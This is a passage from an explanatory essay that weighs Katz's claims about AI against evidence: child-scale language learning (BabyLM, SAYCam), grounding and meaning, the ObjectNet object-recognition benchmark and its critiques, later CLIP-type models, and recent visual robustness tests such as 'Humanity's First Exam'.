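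That is impressive for models that have no visual input, but the comparison is tilted in their favor because many went through their training text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. They also did much worse on rarer constructions, and models of the GPT-2 type hardly beat chance on forming questions. More childlike text did not reliably help. Two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words, one on conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, got the same score on the common test.

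If Katz is right about efficiency, adding images should help, but so far it has not done so reliably. BabyLM has a category for models that learn from text and captioned pictures, but no entry in 2024 beat the organizers' baseline models. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wrote that such models "remain difficult to train", perhaps because of how the organizers had set up the category.

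For data closer to what a baby sees than captioned pictures from the web, researchers use SAYCam, a set of weekly recordings from cameras worn by three infants between about 6 and 32 months old. The speech is mostly caregivers giving simple instructions and descriptions, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025). In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours from one of these children, pairing video frames with what adults were saying at the time. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that the model learned to match words with objects and could apply those words to new examples.

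This is the best evidence that Katz's approach can work with a real child's experience. But matching nouns to objects is a small part of language, and the method does not seem to extend easily to the rest. Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from 31 children, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. Both did little better than chance. The same designs performed almost as well as CLIP, a commercial-scale model, when trained on a similar amount of carefully captioned images.

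The difference lies in how well the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing real pairs of words and images with randomly shuffled ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The captioned images scored 0.92 and the infant recordings 0.01, so what adults said had almost no detectable connection with what the camera showed at that moment. The model in *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's model on a word-matching test by picking out objects before linking them to words.

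Children learn from this messy input, while current models mostly can't. Katz may still be right that perception makes language easier to learn, but these results suggest that a learner also needs some way to work out what a speaker is talking about, which a camera alone does not provide.

### Meaning: what text leaves out

The claim about meaning is the hardest to test because a model's fluency can't disprove it. New York University held a public debate on the question in March 2023, before its conference *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023).

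The usual reply to Katz is that text contains a lot of information about the world. People write about what they see and touch, so a model that learns to predict their words also learns that lemons are yellow and that a large book won't fit in a small box. This would explain how a language model can solve Vafa's stacking problem.

One of two ways to answer this is to say that the information is incomplete, since people seldom write down what everyone knows, or that models fail to use what they have. In The Information Bottleneck's *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), the linguist Tal Linzen discussed why transformers "encode geometry but don't use it". These objections are about ability, and better models could overcome them.

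The other answer is that the information is second-hand. A model trained on text learns what people say about lemons without ever encountering one. Yet people blind from birth also learn about yellow mostly from what others say, and few would claim that the word means nothing to them. Katz could respond that a blind person can hold and taste a lemon and connect "yellow" to those experiences, while a model trained only on text has no such experiences.

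That is a real difference, but it doesn't apply to models that also learn from images. They connect "lemon" with pictures of lemons, much as Katz's parser connected "apple" with apples in a video. Someone who thinks the word still means nothing to these models has to say what else is required, such as touch, action or conscious experience.

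## The claim that test scores overstate real-world performance

Katz was wary of impressive test scores long before GPT-2. In the 2015 lecture, he told his audience to take claims that machines beat people at some visual tasks "with a grain of salt". He said people have always built tools that outdo them. A $5 calculator multiplies better than people do, and a $100 gadget with a huge lookup table can beat them at chess. (Chess programs mostly calculate ahead rather than look moves up, but his point doesn't depend on that.) He argued that if a computer distinguishes 20 breeds of dog better than people can, they shouldn't assume that it has solved vision.

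Katz used "vision" to mean much more than naming what is in a picture. He showed a photo of a sports match and asked who was winning, yellow or red. To answer, you have to know that the colours stand for the people wearing them, that spectators in red don't count, and that the person on the floor is probably losing. He also played a very blurry video, in which a listener saw someone talk on the phone and then turn to a computer. The audience laughed when they saw the sharp version, because they had guessed wrong. Katz said it would be extraordinary if machines could make mistakes like this, which come from knowing what usually happens.

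In this argument, Katz accepted the scores but objected to what people concluded from them. Four years later, his group made the more serious charge that models do badly even at the task the scores measure when the photos change.

### ObjectNet

Object-recognition models, which name the object in a photo, are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photos from Flickr and other websites. People post photos that look nice, so the objects tend to face the camera and appear in familiar places. "You don't tend to see dogs standing on kitchen tables," IBM researcher Dan Gutfreund said in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks*. A model can rely on these patterns, for example by treating a kitchen as a sign that a round object is a plate.

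Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to remove these clues. Katz was one of the team. They varied three things at random: the background (four kinds of room), the viewpoint (three camera angles) and the object's rotation (50 positions). Since no website has such photos, they paid freelancers to take them at home with a phone app:

1. The app offered ten kinds of household object, and the worker chose one that was at hand. It described the object in a few words but almost never showed a picture, which might have steered people towards a typical example.
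2. It named a room, and an animation showed a box with labelled sides turning into the required position.
3. The worker posed the object in the same way, lined it up with the box on the screen and took the photo.
4. Reviewers checked every photo.

Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photos, and 50,000 passed. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photos of a screen, taken by people who didn't have the object. The final set is as large as ImageNet's test set and covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

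ObjectNet has no training set. Most datasets draw their training and test sets from the same source, and subtle similarities between the two raise a model's test score. The researchers also forbade developers to adjust models using ObjectNet's photos. They put a one-pixel red border around each photo so that anyone could check whether copies had ended up in training data.

They tested six well-known models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. It fell from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*. For these figures, an answer was correct if the right label was among five guesses. With a single guess, ResNet-152 got 29%. Seven people scored around 95% on a slightly different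 task, in which they had to say which objects were present in the scene.

Katz told MIT News that the group had made ObjectNet to show that object recognition "continues to be a hard problem" and that "we need better, smarter algorithms." He did not expect more data to be enough: "People feed these detectors huge amounts of data, but there are diminishing returns." He reasoned that nobody can view an object from every angle and in every context.

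### Why the scores fell

A benchmark can give a false picture in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Developers may have tuned their models to the test. If many teams try designs on the same photos and keep those that score best, some of the designs they keep will suit those photos in particular. If test photos leak into the training data, a model can memorize them. In either case, the model's score should fall on new photos collected in the same way. Recht and colleagues collected such photos for ImageNet in 2019, and the best models lost about 11 points, as Borji (2021) notes in *Contemplating real-world object classification*. Even if tuning caused that entire loss, it would explain only about a quarter of the drop on ObjectNet.

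The training and test photos may also share a bias. A model that has learned to expect cows on grass and camels on sand will do well on any test made of typical photos, including new ones, but fail to recognize a cow in the desert.

Faulty labels can also make a test understate a model's performance, the opposite of the problem Katz complained about. Many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 31,250 ImageNet photos rose from 71% to 78% with corrected labels.

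ObjectNet is mainly evidence of shared bias. Barbu and colleagues found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Most of the drop in accuracy disappeared when they kept only the favourable conditions.

That analysis is weaker than it looks because it ranked the conditions separately for each object class before averaging. A typical class has about 160 photos, or 40 for each background. With so few photos, chance alone would usually put the best background more than ten points above the worst.

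*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) provides cleaner evidence. It compared upright and rotated objects so that only the rotation could explain a difference in accuracy. People were nearly 100% accurate, while the best network trained purely on vision reached 82%. Most models that combined vision with language were also less robust than people, but Google's Gemini was an exception.

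Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and trained ResNet-152 on some of its photos. With eight photos per class, its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64, about half the dataset, it reached 50%. When they included all 313 classes, it reached only 31%. The 21-point gain on the shared classes is about half of the original drop, although MIT News reported that the models "improved only slightly".

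The researchers' better reason for calling the gain small was that eight photos per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. But they retrained only the network's last layer and left the visual features learned by the other layers unchanged, so the experiment didn't test what a model would learn from such photos if all its layers could change.

The 40-to-45-point drop probably overstates how much worse a model would do in an actual home. ObjectNet puts chairs in random positions, but most chairs in most kitchens stand upright. A model's accuracy on ordinary household scenes is probably somewhere between its ImageNet and ObjectNet scores. The unusual cases still matter if a mistake would be serious or embarrassing. Katz told Axios that he wanted a robot to recognize an upside-down chair on the floor "and not say it is a backpack".

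### Borji's cropped photos

Ali Borji, a computer vision researcher, thought that ObjectNet conflated recognizing an object with finding the right one in a photo. An ImageNet photo usually shows a single object, but an ObjectNet photo often shows several. A model that answers "table" for a photo of a mug on a table gets no credit, even though it correctly recognized the table. Part of the drop in accuracy might therefore come from the difficulty of finding the right object.

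To test this, Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photos of the shared classes and gave six networks only what was inside the boxes. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. When he tested both the full and cropped photos with his own code, cropping gained 20 to 30 points, partly because his scores on the full photos were lower than theirs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The models in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also did better on the cropped photos.

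So perhaps a quarter to a third of the original drop came from clutter. It is hard to say how much of that counts against ObjectNet, because cropping removes most of the background as well as the other objects. Some of the gain may come from removing an unfamiliar room, and ObjectNet was meant to expose models' reliance on familiar backgrounds.

Borji agreed with the main finding. He calculated that even adding 25 points to the best original results would not have closed the gap. He also looked through the photos and found many that were hard for people, though he called this part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal.

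### Later models and "diminishing returns"

The gap closed within a few years. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learns from web photos and their accompanying text instead of from a fixed list of labels. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the numbers for a photo and its caption closer together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new photo, the model compares it with the name of each possible object and picks the closest match.

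The table shows single-guess accuracy, in percent, for CLIP and later models of this type. The figures come from *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) and *Perception Encoder* (2025), which seems to contain the most recent published ObjectNet scores.

| Model | Image-text pairs | ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | about 0.4 billion | 76.2 | 72.3 |
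| ALIGN (2021) | 1.7 billion | 76.4 | 72.2 |
| BASIC (2021) | 6.6 billion | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 10 billion | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 5.4 billion | 85.4 | 88.2 |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 of its classes, so the two columns are not exactly comparable. Still, the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet shrank from more than 40 points to about 4 with CLIP, and the 2025 models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. None of these models were trained on ImageNet's labelled photos, which supports the explanation that the older models had learned patterns specific to ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise found that CLIP models did better on ObjectNet and several similar tests than their ImageNet scores would predict.

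The best model still gets only 79.0% when it has to choose among all 313 classes. The photos have been online since 2019, so some may have entered the training data despite their red borders.

Katz was right about diminishing returns in the literal sense. Barbu and colleagues cited evidence that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data again. ALIGN had four times as much data as CLIP and gained nothing. BASIC gained ten points over CLIP, but it needed 16 times as much data and a larger model.

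But if he meant that more data would not make models robust to odd angles and backgrounds, later results on ObjectNet are evidence against him. The ObjectNet paper said that the benefits of data "eventually saturate" and that larger changes to model design might bring the next big improvement. Instead, much of the improvement came when models were trained on billions of captioned photos. A model trained on enough objects from enough angles doesn't need to have seen each object from every angle.

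Later results give more support to his call for better algorithms. Perception Encoder beats BASIC by six points on ObjectNet with less data, so the training method matters as well as the amount of data. Part of that method, a short round of training on 22 million videos, raised the ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2% but the ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. Videos often show an object from changing angles, which may be why they helped more on ObjectNet.

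Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Xray-Visual Models* that larger models and datasets still bring steady improvement. Their model, trained on more than 15 billion image-text pairs from Facebook and Instagram, reached 89.3% on ImageNet. Showing a small model more photos of rare things and fewer of common ones raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7%. But they also found that existing vision models lose a lot of accuracy on real-world data, as Katz's group had said in 2019.

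The group had also planned to study why some photos are hard for people, for example by giving them less time to look. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) cites a 2023 paper in which Mayo, Katz and others took this up, on calibrating dataset difficulty to viewing time. Such a measure could help show whether a high score comes mostly from easy photos.

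### Humanity's First Exam

Today's leading models can answer questions about images as well as name objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests how reliably they do this with 544 questions that most people can answer. For example, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

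The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

On a single try, the five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated runs and all the variations in a group, the average was 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and one of the weaker models scored only 18.6%.

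Much of the drop comes from the stricter scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still informative, because someone who wants software to read a thousand forms without supervision cares about consistency, which a single-try score overstates.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, though. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that would look absurd to people. They also chose questions that most people can answer, but people might not get every one right every time.

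Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Eleven years after the lecture, Katz's suspicion of claims about superhuman vision still has some basis.

The claim doesn't hold for every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions about relations, such as which of two things is closer to a third, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions that involved a distance limit, such as how many objects are near another, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered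 different subsets of the questions.

### What carries over to language

ObjectNet's 40-to-45-point drop can't tell us how far a language model's score would fall, but shared bias occurs in text too. Watson, for example, discounted the category "U.S. Cities" and answered Toronto. Rewording a question without changing its meaning is the equivalent of turning a chair upside down. When researchers paraphrased pronoun problems, every model they tested did worse.

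Such controls are harder to design for language. Barbu and colleagues could list four rooms and 50 rotations, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request, and slightly different wording can change the meaning. Leaks are also a bigger problem, as the original pronoun test showed.

Humanity's First Exam partly addresses both problems. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions that had not leaked and tested variations of each, an approach for which they cite Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and all the other categories, including arithmetic, following instructions and common sense, accounted for the rest. For the best models, then, Katz's claim now has more force for vision than for short written questions. The exam leaves out longer conversations and tasks that require a model to use other software, where one early mistake can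 spoil everything that follows.
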